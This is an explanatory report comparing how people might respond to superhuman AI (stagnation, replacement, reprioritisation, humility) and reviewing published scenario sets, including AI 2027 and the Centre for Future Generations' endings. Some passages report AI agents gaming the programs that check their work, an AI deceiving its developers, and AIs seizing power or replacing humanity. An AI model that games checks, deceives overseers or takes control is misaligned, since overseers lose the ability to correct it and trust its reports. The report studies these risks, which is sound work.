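# How humanity might respond to AI that surpasses human intelligence: stagnation, replacement, reprioritisation and humility compared

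## The question and the four responses compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to surpass people at nearly every kind of cognitive work, from research and planning to argument and advice. Philosophers, economists, mathematicians and AI researchers have asked how people would then live, and most of their answers fall into four groups. In stagnation, human skill, effort and culture stop developing because machines do the work. In replacement, AI takes over the roles, power or existence of humanity. In reprioritisation, people stop prizing what machines do better and give more weight to other goods. Humility means people accepting that they are not the most intelligent beings and adjusting their claims, judgement or ambitions accordingly.

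### AGI, superintelligence, scenarios and forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a capable person can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, sets a lower bar for AGI (the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks) and a higher one for superintelligence. By that standard, a superintelligence would have to outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

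They also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, on which a system is superintelligent once a large group of people working with it achieves no more than the system achieves alone. They set it aside, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still be needed to put the system to uses that people find worthwhile. People can be outperformed without being superfluous, and much of the disagreement about the four responses is over how far the first leads to the second. Genewein and colleagues add that no superintelligence would be omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligent system.

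A forecast states how likely an event is, and anyone can score it once the outcome is known. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, about the Millennium problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a prize of $1 million. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, they gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year. A proof of one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, followed in November. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. If that proof counts as a solution, the superforecasters score (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, where a forecast of 90% would have scored 0.01. One bad score is only weak evidence of poor forecasting,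 because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

A scenario is a consistent account of how events could unfold, not a claim that they will. Detailed scenarios are nearly always improbable. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. It can still be useful because it shows which steps lead to which, where someone could intervene, and whether a plan that suits the expected future would fail badly in another.

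For AI, a further reason is that the middle of a forecast may be of little use to a decision-maker. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (the combined result of better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms) grows about tenfold a year, and they warn that errors in such rates compound. If the true factor were 5 or 20, the two projections for ten years ahead would differ about a millionfold. A few worked-out scenarios may be a better basis for planning than the median of such a wide range.

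### How far AI surpasses people at the end of 2026

AI now surpasses people at some cognitive work, roughly the tasks whose results a machine can check, and falls well short of them at tasks that call for judgement. On 20 November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with its model Claude. The communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also published new results on 20 November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe as fast progress that is getting harder to measure. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue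 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and that the tasks are all well-defined and easy to verify. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that Google and OpenAI released in autumn 2026 to calculate that models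 succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. At the same success rate, a model of early 2026 reached 4 hours on METR's tasks. Some of that gap arises because METR times programmers with general skills, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's own upward adjustment. On this evidence AI has overtaken people in parts of mathematics and programming, but AGI in the sense above has not arrived.

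### The fourth decentering

Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, make the best-known recent attempt to explain what being surpassed would mean. Their peer-reviewed article, *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution*, argues that AI continues a historical series of blows to human self-importance. Copernicus argued that the Earth is not the centre of the cosmos, Darwin that humans are not the pinnacle of life, and Freud that the conscious self does not control the mind. Freud himself described these three blows as a series and called them "narcissistic wounds". The article adds a fourth, "cognitive decentering", in which AI displaces humans from the perceived apex of intelligence. The thesis does not require machines to be conscious, only that pattern recognition, strategic reasoning and creative work can take place outside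 a brain.

Cambria and colleagues expect two defensive reactions. In denial, people treat AI as a mere tool and insist that it leaves "real" understanding untouched. In catastrophic projection, they imagine a rival super-agent and project their own fears of dependence onto it. Cambria and colleagues think both reactions protect the picture of humans at the centre. This diagnosis is too convenient because it explains the worry without testing whether it is justified, and someone who fears losing control to AI may be defending their self-image and may also be right.

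The historical comparison also has a weakness. Cambria and colleagues are encouraged that societies came to terms with Copernicus and Darwin, but they acknowledge that those revolutions mainly changed what people believed, whereas AI can also change who does the work and who decides. Past acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how societies will respond to AI.

Cambria and colleagues present a thought experiment rather than scenarios. They imagine a world in which AI reliably outperforms humans in all cognitive domains, including ethical deliberation, and ask what people would still have to be proud of. They answer that people could stop measuring their worth by performance and emphasise "ethical responsibility and collective flourishing", along with wisdom, empathy and cooperation. But since AI is also better at ethical deliberation in this world, the answer holds only if being responsible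 for a decision is different from being good at making it. That may well be so (parents are responsible for their children whether or not a stranger would raise them better), but Cambria and colleagues do not argue the point, and in places they call the remaining human capacities unique only "for the time being".

### The four responses

Cambria and colleagues discuss humility, redefined value and the risk of deskilling in their article, but they do not compare the four responses. Others divide the possibilities differently. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe people who deny that AI does anything essential, people who expect it to supersede all human thought, and a "Copernican view", which they favour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) distinguishes dominance by one actor, extinction and replacement, but uses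 "replacement" in a much narrower sense than this report does, to mean only that AI takes over tasks. In a lecture at Gresham College, Jones (2026) considered AI as overlord, a merger of people with AI, and people domesticated by its conveniences. The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence and the future of humanity*, an essay from an Australian security think tank, comes closest to a full list. It touches on something like each of the four responses but does not name them as a set. The four-way division is meant to make comparison easier, and its boundaries are not always clear. Merging brains with machines, for instance, could count as a refusal to stagnate or as a slow form of replacement, depending on when the result stops being human.

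Stagnation on a small scale might look like a classroom where students hand in fluent essays, but each year fewer of them could have framed the question or weighed the evidence themselves. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, a collection of expert opinion, reports seeing this already and expects reliance on AI to weaken those abilities. This is one teacher's impression, and it concerns students rather than a civilisation. Full stagnation would require the same decline among teachers, researchers and textbook writers.

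AI could replace humanity suddenly or gradually. Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don’t work 100%* describes a world where AIs grow the food, run the factories, guide the armies and advise the governments. The AIs might then overthrow people in a sudden revolution, or people might lose control without noticing and dwindle in number over a generation. Replacement could also be voluntary. Successionism is the view that AI would be a rightful heir to humanity and that handing over to it could be good. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that such ideas have gained momentum, that some of their supporters explicitly oppose any human suffering in the process, and that as early as 2015 someone tried to found a religion around worshipping an AI godhead.

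The Strategist's essay illustrates reprioritisation with a person freed from paid work who spends the day as a parent, spouse and friend, providing things "that by definition only humans can fully give to other humans". Its author immediately questions how reassuring this is, because AI has become better at simulating empathy than they expected. Chess is a stronger example. Klowden and Tao observe that it thrives decades after a grandmaster could last beat an engine, so players evidently wanted more from it than being the best.

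Hinton illustrates humility with a future in which "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother" (quoted in Zhao, 2025). Developers would give a superintelligence something like a maternal instinct, built in so deeply that it would keep the instinct even if it could rewrite its own code. Hinton expects the heads of technology companies to dislike the idea, because it drops the assumption that humans must stay in charge.

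These responses can occur together. A chess player who trains with an engine may accept its evaluation of a move, still care about the game, and keep improving. This combines humility and reprioritisation without stagnation. One response can also lead to another, as when stagnation turns into replacement. Officials who stop practising the analysis that AI does for them might be unable to check its advice after some years, and eventually nobody would have a reason to ask for their approval. *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises a similar possibility, in which loss of control begins as partial and voluntary and then becomes permanent and coercive.

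The officials in that example never decided to be replaced. Stagnation also usually comes about without a decision, through many small conveniences, although it has advocates. Splice Today's *Unleashing Powerful Forces* quotes Klowden and Tao on people who find the exercise of human intellect tedious and want to automate it quickly to make room for leisure. Replacement can happen by force or drift, but successionists would choose it. Reprioritisation and humility normally involve some change of mind, but circumstances can also impose them, as when a person stops taking pride in a skill because nobody pays for it. Whether a response is chosen matters because people can argue against a choice before they make it, whereas they can't argue against drift until they notice it.

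### Stagnation and a stall in AI progress

Stagnation here refers to people, not to AI, which may be advancing quickly at the time. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a stall in AI progress in a scenario called "The Plateau". In it, 2026 models still make basic reasoning errors, a shortage of data limits progress, and AI agents learn to game the programs that check their work. If AI stopped there, people would still be better than AI at many things and would not face the question of how to live with a superior intelligence.

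AI progress in 2026 does not look like that plateau. Naam, a sceptic about fast timelines, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR thinks AI-assisted research probably explains most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that greater spending explains much of it, which leaves open how long the acceleration can last. Even a stall would not protect human skill, because people could let many abilities lapse as machines no more capable than today's became cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

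### Three yardsticks

Three things that a response could change serve to compare the accounts, and each comes with a test question.

- **What people value.** If a machine did this better and for almost nothing, would people still want to do it themselves, or want another person to do it?
- **How institutions work.** Would a government, firm or school still have to listen to people if it no longer needed their work, their taxes or their expertise?
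- **Which technologies people build.** What would people who respond in this way fund, delay or forbid, and could they later reverse the decision?

Applied to each response in its pure form, the questions give roughly these answers.

| Response | What people value | How institutions work | Which technologies people build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Results and ease, more than practice | People keep their posts and approve what they cannot check | Whatever saves effort |
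| Replacement | Human wishes lose their force, or people side with their successors | AI systems make the decisions that count | AI systems choose, or people deliberately build heirs |
| Reprioritisation | Care, company, play and taking part | Status and income depend less on cognitive performance | AI for output, with some activities kept for people |
| Humility | Good outcomes, more than being the best | People defer where AI has proved more reliable | AI that looks after people, or limits on AI they could not control |

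Humility is the least settled of the four responses, and Hinton has put his name to two versions of it. In the article with Cambria and colleagues, people collaborate with AI and keep ethical oversight of what it proposes. In the image of AI as a mother and humanity as her baby, people have no such oversight and depend on the AI caring about them. Both versions accept that humans are no longer the most intelligent beings. A parliament that adopted the first version would fund auditors, whereas the second would require it to make sure the AI had the right character before switching it on.

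## Published sets of scenarios and how they were built

Hinton's image of a mother and baby illustrates one response. Other authors have published sets of futures, and how they built each set strongly influences which human responses appear in it. Some made a list. Others asked two or three questions and named each combination of answers, or went through hundreds of combinations and discarded most of them. AI 2027 is a single story, written in instalments, with two endings.

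### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve outcomes in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. In three, superintelligence never arrives, because a surveillance state bans the research ("1984"), people return to a pre-technological, Amish-style life ("Reversion"), or humanity destroys itself by other means first ("Self-destruction"). In "Gatekeeper", people build one superintelligence to prevent a second while otherwise interfering as little as possible. In "Enslaved God", they confine a superintelligence and use what it invents. In two outcomes, people live peacefully beside cyborgs and uploads (human minds copied into computers). Property rights keep the peace in "Libertarian Utopia", which also has superintelligences, whereas in "Egalitarian Utopia", property is abolished and everyone has a guaranteed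 income.

AI holds the power in the other five scenarios. It enforces strict rules that most people approve of ("Benevolent Dictator"), steers events so discreetly that many doubt it exists ("Protector God"), keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals ("Zookeeper"), or gets rid of humanity by a method nobody understands ("Conquerors"). In "Descendants" it replaces humanity, and people view it as proud parents view a gifted child.

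The outcomes differ mainly in whether superintelligence exists, who controls it and how it treats people. No rule generates the list, so readers cannot tell from it which outcomes are missing. The outcomes also do not always differ in what the AI does. Much of the difference between Benevolent Dictator and Zookeeper is in how people feel about being looked after. Tegmark's dictator divides the Earth into sectors, so a person can spend a week learning physics the AI has discovered and the weekend in a sector devoted to pleasure, but some inhabitants find this life hollow and resent having no say in humanity's future.

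### Two decision trees and a sorting of experts

The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak modelled *Five Worlds of AI* on five worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995 for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve. Each of Impagliazzo's worlds corresponds to a different resolution of the field's central open problems. Only one of them can be real, and which one is a fixed mathematical fact, though no mathematician knows the answer. Aaronson and Barak point out that the effects of AI also depend on law, discovery and society, so humanity could end up in a mixture of their worlds or move from one to another.

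Their five worlds come from about three questions. If AI progress stalls, the result is "AI-Fizzle", in which AI is useful but disappointing, like nuclear power. If progress continues, the next question is whether AI remains a tool or becomes something like a new species. AI that remains a tool leads to "Futurama" if its effects are good on the whole and to "AI-Dystopia" if they are bad. AI that becomes something like a new species leads to "Singularia" if it treats people kindly and to "Paperclipalypse" if it wipes them out.

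People do little in these worlds. In Futurama they get used to AI, and most feel no more inferior to it than to a car that outruns them. In AI-Dystopia many lose their jobs, and everyone loses an old protection against tyranny, the human ability to refuse orders. Aaronson and Barak concede that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. The last question in that part of the tree is therefore partly about values, and two people who agree on every fact could answer it differently.

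The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne built a stricter tree from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and each can fail in two main ways. The first fails if AI never becomes powerful enough, either because the science proves too hard ("technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research ("cultural plateau"). The second fails if extremely powerful AI arrives but its goals keep it from destroying people ("alignment"), or if people reliably detect and disable any system that would ("oversight").

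The tree yields a probability. Let p₁ to p₄ be the chances that each survival story comes true, given that the ones before it have failed. Destruction requires all four to fail:

P(doom) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

Someone who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance gets a probability of doom of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 90% each, the probability is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. This ninefold difference in confidence in each story changes the estimate of doom by a factor of more than 6,500.

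This method helps show where two people disagree, but it's less useful for measuring risk, because the answer also depends on how many layers the author draws. Someone who treated the two plateaus as a single story, and still gave every story 50%, would get 12.5% instead of 6%. The result also depends on what counts as survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice as failures to survive, but not a world in which AI replaces human government and leaves people free in their private lives.

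Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give different advice for each story. People who believe in a technical plateau can set aside doom and worry about lesser harms, such as misinformation and enfeeblement. Those who hope for alignment have reason to treat AI systems as partners, perhaps with rights, and even to invest in the space industry so that humans and AIs compete less for resources. For oversight, they recommend spending on tools to catch and disable dangerous systems. Their advice for a cultural plateau is the most uncomfortable, because serious accidents would probably bring about the ban, so safety work that prevents a small accident may also prevent the ban that would have stopped a fatal one. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn an accident or a near miss into a ban, but they do not conclude that anyone should let accidents happen.

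*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts expert opinions rather than futures, but it also distinguishes them mainly by how fast AI will advance and whether its makers can keep control of it. Followers of the dominance doctrine expect fast progress and lasting control, so they think the first actor to build superintelligence can subdue everyone else. Followers of the extinction doctrine expect equally fast progress but no control. Under the replacement doctrine, which concerns only the automation of jobs, progress is slower and civilisation carries on, with people still taking part in the economy, "even if only as capital holders and consumers".

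### Morphological analysis, step by step

An author can keep every combination of answers to three questions in view, but nine questions require some procedure. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (July 2025), whose ten endings include "The Plateau", used morphological analysis, which builds scenarios from every possible combination of a few chosen factors.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change major decisions on policy, investment or research. It cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible, leaving out factors that were mostly causes or effects of the others. It then turned each one into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. Automated AI research counts as "yes" if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A US–China race counts as "yes" if both governments have launched large projects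 (over $10 billion, for instance) to gain a decisive advantage. An international agreement counts as "yes" if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on AI development.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. Three of them have eight, few enough to print:

| Automated AI research | US–China race | Binding agreement | Verdict |
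|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Keep: gradual progress |
| No | No | Yes | Keep, or merge with the row above |
| No | Yes | No | Discard |
| No | Yes | Yes | Discard |
| Yes | No | No | Keep: fast progress led by companies |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep: fast progress under a treaty |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep: arms race |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open to argument |

The Centre discarded two rows because it rules out an arms race without automated research. It reasons that governments would not make AI a top security priority unless AI were speeding up its own development. This rule removes a quarter of all combinations, two of the eight here and 128 of the full 512. It is open to doubt, since states have raced to build many weapons that could not improve themselves. The last row presents the opposite difficulty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while they competed, so a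 race under a binding treaty is possible even though it sounds contradictory. The grid ensures that someone considers every combination, but they may still misjudge it.

The Centre for Future Generations explains its judgements openly, so readers can find the weak ones. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is a reasonable way to prepare officials for trouble, but it means readers can't infer how likely a bleak future is from the share of bleak endings in the set. The Centre also made a slip in one of its published exclusions, where it treated a narrow American lead over China as at least a year, although it had defined a narrow lead as less than a year.

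After discarding the weak combinations, the Centre grouped the rest into about ten typical cases, drafted a year-by-year story for each and sent the drafts to 20 experts. It revised the scenarios in response to their comments. For example, the Centre had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense stand-off was just as plausible, so the arms race scenario now has both endings. The group, which excluded people employed in the AI industry, included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027. The Centre also used AI 2027's projections as an upper limit for its estimates of computing power, so agreement between the two sets of scenarios is not independent confirmation. The Centre considered attaching probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it.

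The scenarios in the finished set differ mainly in whether automated research makes progress fast or leaves it gradual, and in whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI. In them, presidents and chief executives make most of the decisions, while the public worries, protests and adapts.

The exceptions are the most interesting passages on how people would live with superior machines. In "Diplomacy", millions become "AI-refusers" who hold technology-free gatherings and support businesses that guarantee human service. In "Take-off", leaders of organisations approve whatever the AI recommends because it is nearly always right. In one of that story's two endings, caregivers, artists and mentors gain prestige, while many people withdraw from civic life. Humanity then deliberately slows progress to decide what future it wants. In the other ending, AIs with conflicting goals seize power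 and leave people a network of comfortable safe zones totalling about the area of North America. People there live without struggle or purpose, and by 2196 only 220 million are left.

### AI 2027 and its grading

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation led by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027 in April 2025. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would most plausibly happen next, and tested its ideas in tabletop exercises in which people played governments and companies. Kokotajlo had used a similar approach in 2021 for *What 2026 looks like*, a single detailed timeline that the Centre for Future Generations counts among the models for its own work.

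In the story, AI systems take over most of the research at the leading American company during 2027, and staff find signs that the newest system is deceiving them. A small committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to carry on. In the "race" ending, it carries on, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops, has the system rebuilt so that researchers can follow its reasoning, and keeps control of the superintelligence that follows. This second ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome as well, though it still leaves enormous power with a committee that nobody elected for the purpose.

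The story gives dates, so its predictions can be checked against events. Early in 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at roughly 65% of the story's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If that pace held, two years of the story would take about three years in reality.

That is a respectable result for a detailed forecast, but the authors graded it themselves. This matters most for the qualitative predictions, where a grade of "on course" could be generous. The predictions for 2025 were also easier to make, because they mostly extend trends that were already visible when the authors wrote the story. The claims that made it famous, about deception, the committee and the two endings, come later. Good results for 2025 are therefore some evidence about the authors' judgement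 of AI progress, but hardly any about how people would respond to it.

### Which responses the scenarios contain

The table below sorts 33 scenarios by the four responses. A question mark means the classification depends on something about the people that the description doesn't specify.

| Set | Stagnation | Replacement | Reprioritisation | Humility | None of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
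| Twelve outcomes | Gatekeeper (?) | Protector God, Zookeeper, Conquerors, Descendants | Egalitarian Utopia (?) | Benevolent Dictator | Libertarian Utopia, Enslaved God, 1984, Reversion, Self-destruction |
| Five worlds | – | Paperclipalypse | Futurama | Singularia (?) | AI-Fizzle, AI-Dystopia |
| Survival stories | – | – | – | Alignment (?) | Technical plateau, Cultural plateau, Oversight |
| Ten endings | Loss of Control (in the safe zones) | Loss of Control | Licensed Utopia, The Cognitive Revolution, Multipolar World (?) | The Cognitive Revolution | A Bright Winter, Decentralised Mayhem, The Agent Economy, Silicon Blackmail, Unstable Pause, Hot War |
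| AI 2027 | – | Race | – | – | Slowdown |

Seventeen of the 33 scenarios fit none of the four responses. In most of these, either AI never surpasses people or the story is about which humans control it. The stories about control leave out how people would live once AI was better at thinking than they were.

Authors have worked out replacement more fully than any other response. Their accounts include villains, dates and causes, at least when replacement happens by force. They mostly treat gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions stop depending on them, as a stage on the way to a more dramatic outcome.

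Stagnation is much rarer. Its only clear treatment is a few sentences about the safe zones in Loss of Control, where people stagnate after they have already lost control. None of the sets follows a society that still governs itself while its teachers, engineers and officials slowly stop learning. Stagnation may be hard to present as a story because it involves so few events.

Reprioritisation does appear, usually as a reward at the end of a happy story. In Licensed Utopia, families have more leisure and form new communities, schools turn to critical thinking and emotional intelligence, and nobody seems to find the change difficult for long. Multipolar World has a less cheerful version, in which many workers stop investing in their careers and spend more time with their families because they can't tell what to prepare for. Humility gets even less attention. Aaronson and Barak describe people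 in Singularia living alongside benevolent gods, but do not say whether those people are grateful, bored or ashamed.

The methods are part of the explanation. Each of these authors started by asking how far AI gets, who controls it or what it wants. The ten endings show this most clearly because the Centre for Future Generations published the factors it dropped. These included a public backlash, with more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut AI progress down, and at least half of Americans perceiving AI as conscious. The Centre classed both as causes of other factors, mainly of an international agreement, and dropped job losses as an effect. Those decisions are defensible if the aim is to find nine independent factors, but they removed most of what ordinary people think and do from the process that generated the scenarios. It could return only as detail when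 the authors wrote the stories.

### What a story's probability shows

A story of eight independent steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of about 17%. If all eight share a cause, such as fast progress in automated research, they will tend to happen together or not at all, and the story could be up to 80% likely. If some steps make others less likely, the probability could fall to zero. Readers usually overestimate the probability of such a story because each plausible step makes the next easier to picture.

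This is a good reason to doubt any one story, but not to dismiss its ending, because many different stories can end the same way. An exchange under Aaronson and Barak's essay shows the difference. They write that in the usual depiction of Paperclipalypse, an AI pursues one strong and oddly specific goal, such as making paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, objected that a mind with a thousand desires would be just as dangerous if some of them called for endless resources and none called for happy humans. Barak replied that the essay presents the single goal only as the standard picture. Yudkowsky has a point about the logic, because ruling out the paperclip goal makes one story less likely without weakening the general worry, which has to be argued on other grounds.

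The same holds for comfortable endings. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne complain that critics call stories of destruction speculative while relying on unexamined stories of survival. They want to move the burden of proof onto the sceptics, which goes too far, since anyone who claims that doom is likely has to argue for it too. But they are right that "people will adapt" also assumes a series of events. In Licensed Utopia, adaptation depends on a breakthrough in reading AI systems' inner workings, a treaty between rivals, an effective inspectorate and governments willing to redistribute wealth on a large scale.

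### Whether scenarios narrow what people can imagine

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, object to the whole practice of telling such stories. They use the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared and institutionally backed picture of the good future a technology could bring, to compare three texts: a warning of extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which opposes present-day harms. Although the three disagree about nearly everything, Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each presents a future that is more or less fixed unless the world adopts its proposed remedy. They argue that this narrows the policies governments consider, and that regulators would do better to watch what AI systems do in practice and adjust.

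Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared 2024 essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He found that both men prophesy despite saying they are not prophets, treat advanced AI as the next stage of history, and admit risks while staying optimistic overall. Each also makes his company seem indispensable without presenting it as a business. Neither essay mentions futures in which someone else leads or development goes more slowly.

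Neither study examined the scenario sets described here or showed that the texts it did examine changed anyone's mind. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and Barkett says his method can't establish how readers respond. Still, parts of the criticism apply to these sets. They share people as well as assumptions, as the overlap between AI 2027 and the Centre's experts shows. Some scenarios also suit their authors. In Multipolar World, from a European think tank, the EU becomes central to global enforcement and wins agreement to build its own advanced AI. Barkett would have readers notice such details, though this one proves nothing about motive, since the Centre writes for policymakers and European ones need to know where Europe would stand.

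Scenarios are easier to criticise when their assumptions are explicit. Aaronson and Barak hope that stating assumptions openly will ground the debate on AI risk. Anyone who disagrees with the survival stories can substitute other numbers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade AI 2027 because it gave dates for its predictions. Altman's and Amodei's essays contain much less that critics can check or revise in these ways.

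The reply works better against the charge of serving the authors than against the charge of narrowing, because readers can easily dispute an answer in the grid but will find it much harder to notice a missing question. The Centre for Future Generations makes omissions easier to spot than most do by publishing the factors it rejected. A critic who thinks public opinion would decide the matter could restore the backlash factor, with its threshold, and work through 1,024 combinations instead of 512. The published list did not include whether people still want to do things that machines do better, so the critic would have to define that factor from scratch.

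## Stagnation: the argument that people would stop developing

The published scenario sets contain almost nothing about a society that stays in charge of its machines while its people gradually stop learning. The fullest account of such a decline is Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909). Its characters live alone underground in identical rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music, medicine and company at the press of a button. They spend their days exchanging ideas and listening to lectures. One admired lecturer warns against "first-hand ideas" and recommends learning about the French Revolution only through a long chain of commentators. When the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, hardly anyone objects.

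The Machine's designers left full instructions, and their successors each mastered one portion of them. The better people knew their own duties, the less they understood their neighbours', until nobody understood the whole Machine. When faults appear, Vashti, the main character, complains about gasping noises in her music, and the repair committee tells her that she can only complain to the Central Committee through the repair committee. The noises continue, and she comes to hear them as part of the melody. Later the beds stop arriving, and the committee admits that the repair system itself needs repair. Eventually the Machine stops completely, and the people underground die.

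The computer scientist Stuart Russell recommends the story as a study of what he calls enfeeblement. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for everyone who has ever lived, and says they did so because they had to. He thinks the culture of rewarding learning with grades and Nobel prizes exists mostly because competence was useful, and that it could "decay very rapidly" once competence is not. To show that curiosity doesn't come naturally, he points to children raised by wolves, who do not write poetry or study physics. But those children also grew up without language or human care, so their case suggests that curiosity needs a culture, not that it needs a practical use.

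### The argument in steps

The enfeeblement argument has four steps:

1. A machine does a task better and more cheaply than people do.
2. People lose the main reason to learn the task, so fewer of them learn it.
3. Fewer people can tell when the machine is wrong, or put it right.
4. Institutions hand the checking to machines too, which removes another reason to learn, and dependence deepens.

Translation shows how people might stop developing a skill. Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* describes a subtitle translator, Petr, whose agencies now send him machine translations to check for accuracy and make "a bit more 'human'". Petr can do this because he spent years translating. Someone who starts out checking machine translations may never develop the ear for jokes that the work requires.

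The loss would also be slow to appear. Suppose that careers in a profession last 40 years and the number of new entrants suddenly falls by 90%. After 20 years the profession still has 55% of its former size, because half of the original members have yet to retire. After 40 years it has 10%, and most of the people who could have trained a new generation have gone. Experiments can measure how much skill individuals lose when they rely on AI, but they would barely detect a decline caused by people never learning the skill.

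The third step is weaker than it looks, because judging a result is often easier than producing it. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to cook, and software can verify a proof that few mathematicians could have found. The step holds best for work whose faults take years to appear, such as a pension reform or a school curriculum.

Vinding's *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* gives a further reason for doubt, arguing that people could understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. It quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks such understanding depends mainly on abstract thought and on knowing a lot about minds in general, both of which goldfish lack. But a population that had stopped studying would be short of that knowledge, so the argument answers the claim that people could never follow what AI does much better than it answers the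 claim that they would stop trying.

A larger difficulty is that Forster's ending requires a machine that breaks down. AI that surpassed people at everything would also be better at repairs, so a shortage of human engineers would not in itself be dangerous. Two worries would remain. The first is that the AI might work perfectly but pursue slightly wrong goals, which people would notice only if they knew what they wanted. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell, asks how children who never have to do anything would become informed enough to work that out. The second is that the loss would be bad even if nothing ever went wrong. Russell takes this view and ranks a future without human purpose as a disaster alongside nuclear war and climate change. People who care only about comfort and safety have little reason to agree with him.

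### Severance

The philosopher John Danaher describes a related difficulty, the severance problem, in which automation cuts the link between a person's effort and improvements in the world. This can arise even if people keep their skills. A researcher might spend five years skilfully developing a malaria vaccine, but if an AI would have produced the same vaccine in a week, her work has not made the world better.

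In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and Nyholm analyse the problem as a loss of achievement, which they consider a key part of meaningful work. In a summary reposted by Ethical Psychology (2021), they say that automation threatens at least three of the four main conditions for achievement at work. It can make tasks less valuable, reduce what people have to give up to do them, and "sever the causal connection between human effort and workplace outcome". The vaccine researcher still makes sacrifices for work that is no longer connected to the outcome, while an official who approves an AI's findings with one click doesn't make the sacrifices either.

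Severance makes the second step of the enfeeblement argument more plausible. People study medicine partly to make patients better off, and a student who no longer expected to do so would have one less reason to put up with the training. An essay in Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas magazine, expresses the same fear about mathematics. Its writer doesn't much care whether humans become redundant in two years or 200, but dreads what full automation would mean for the value of a life spent on discovery.

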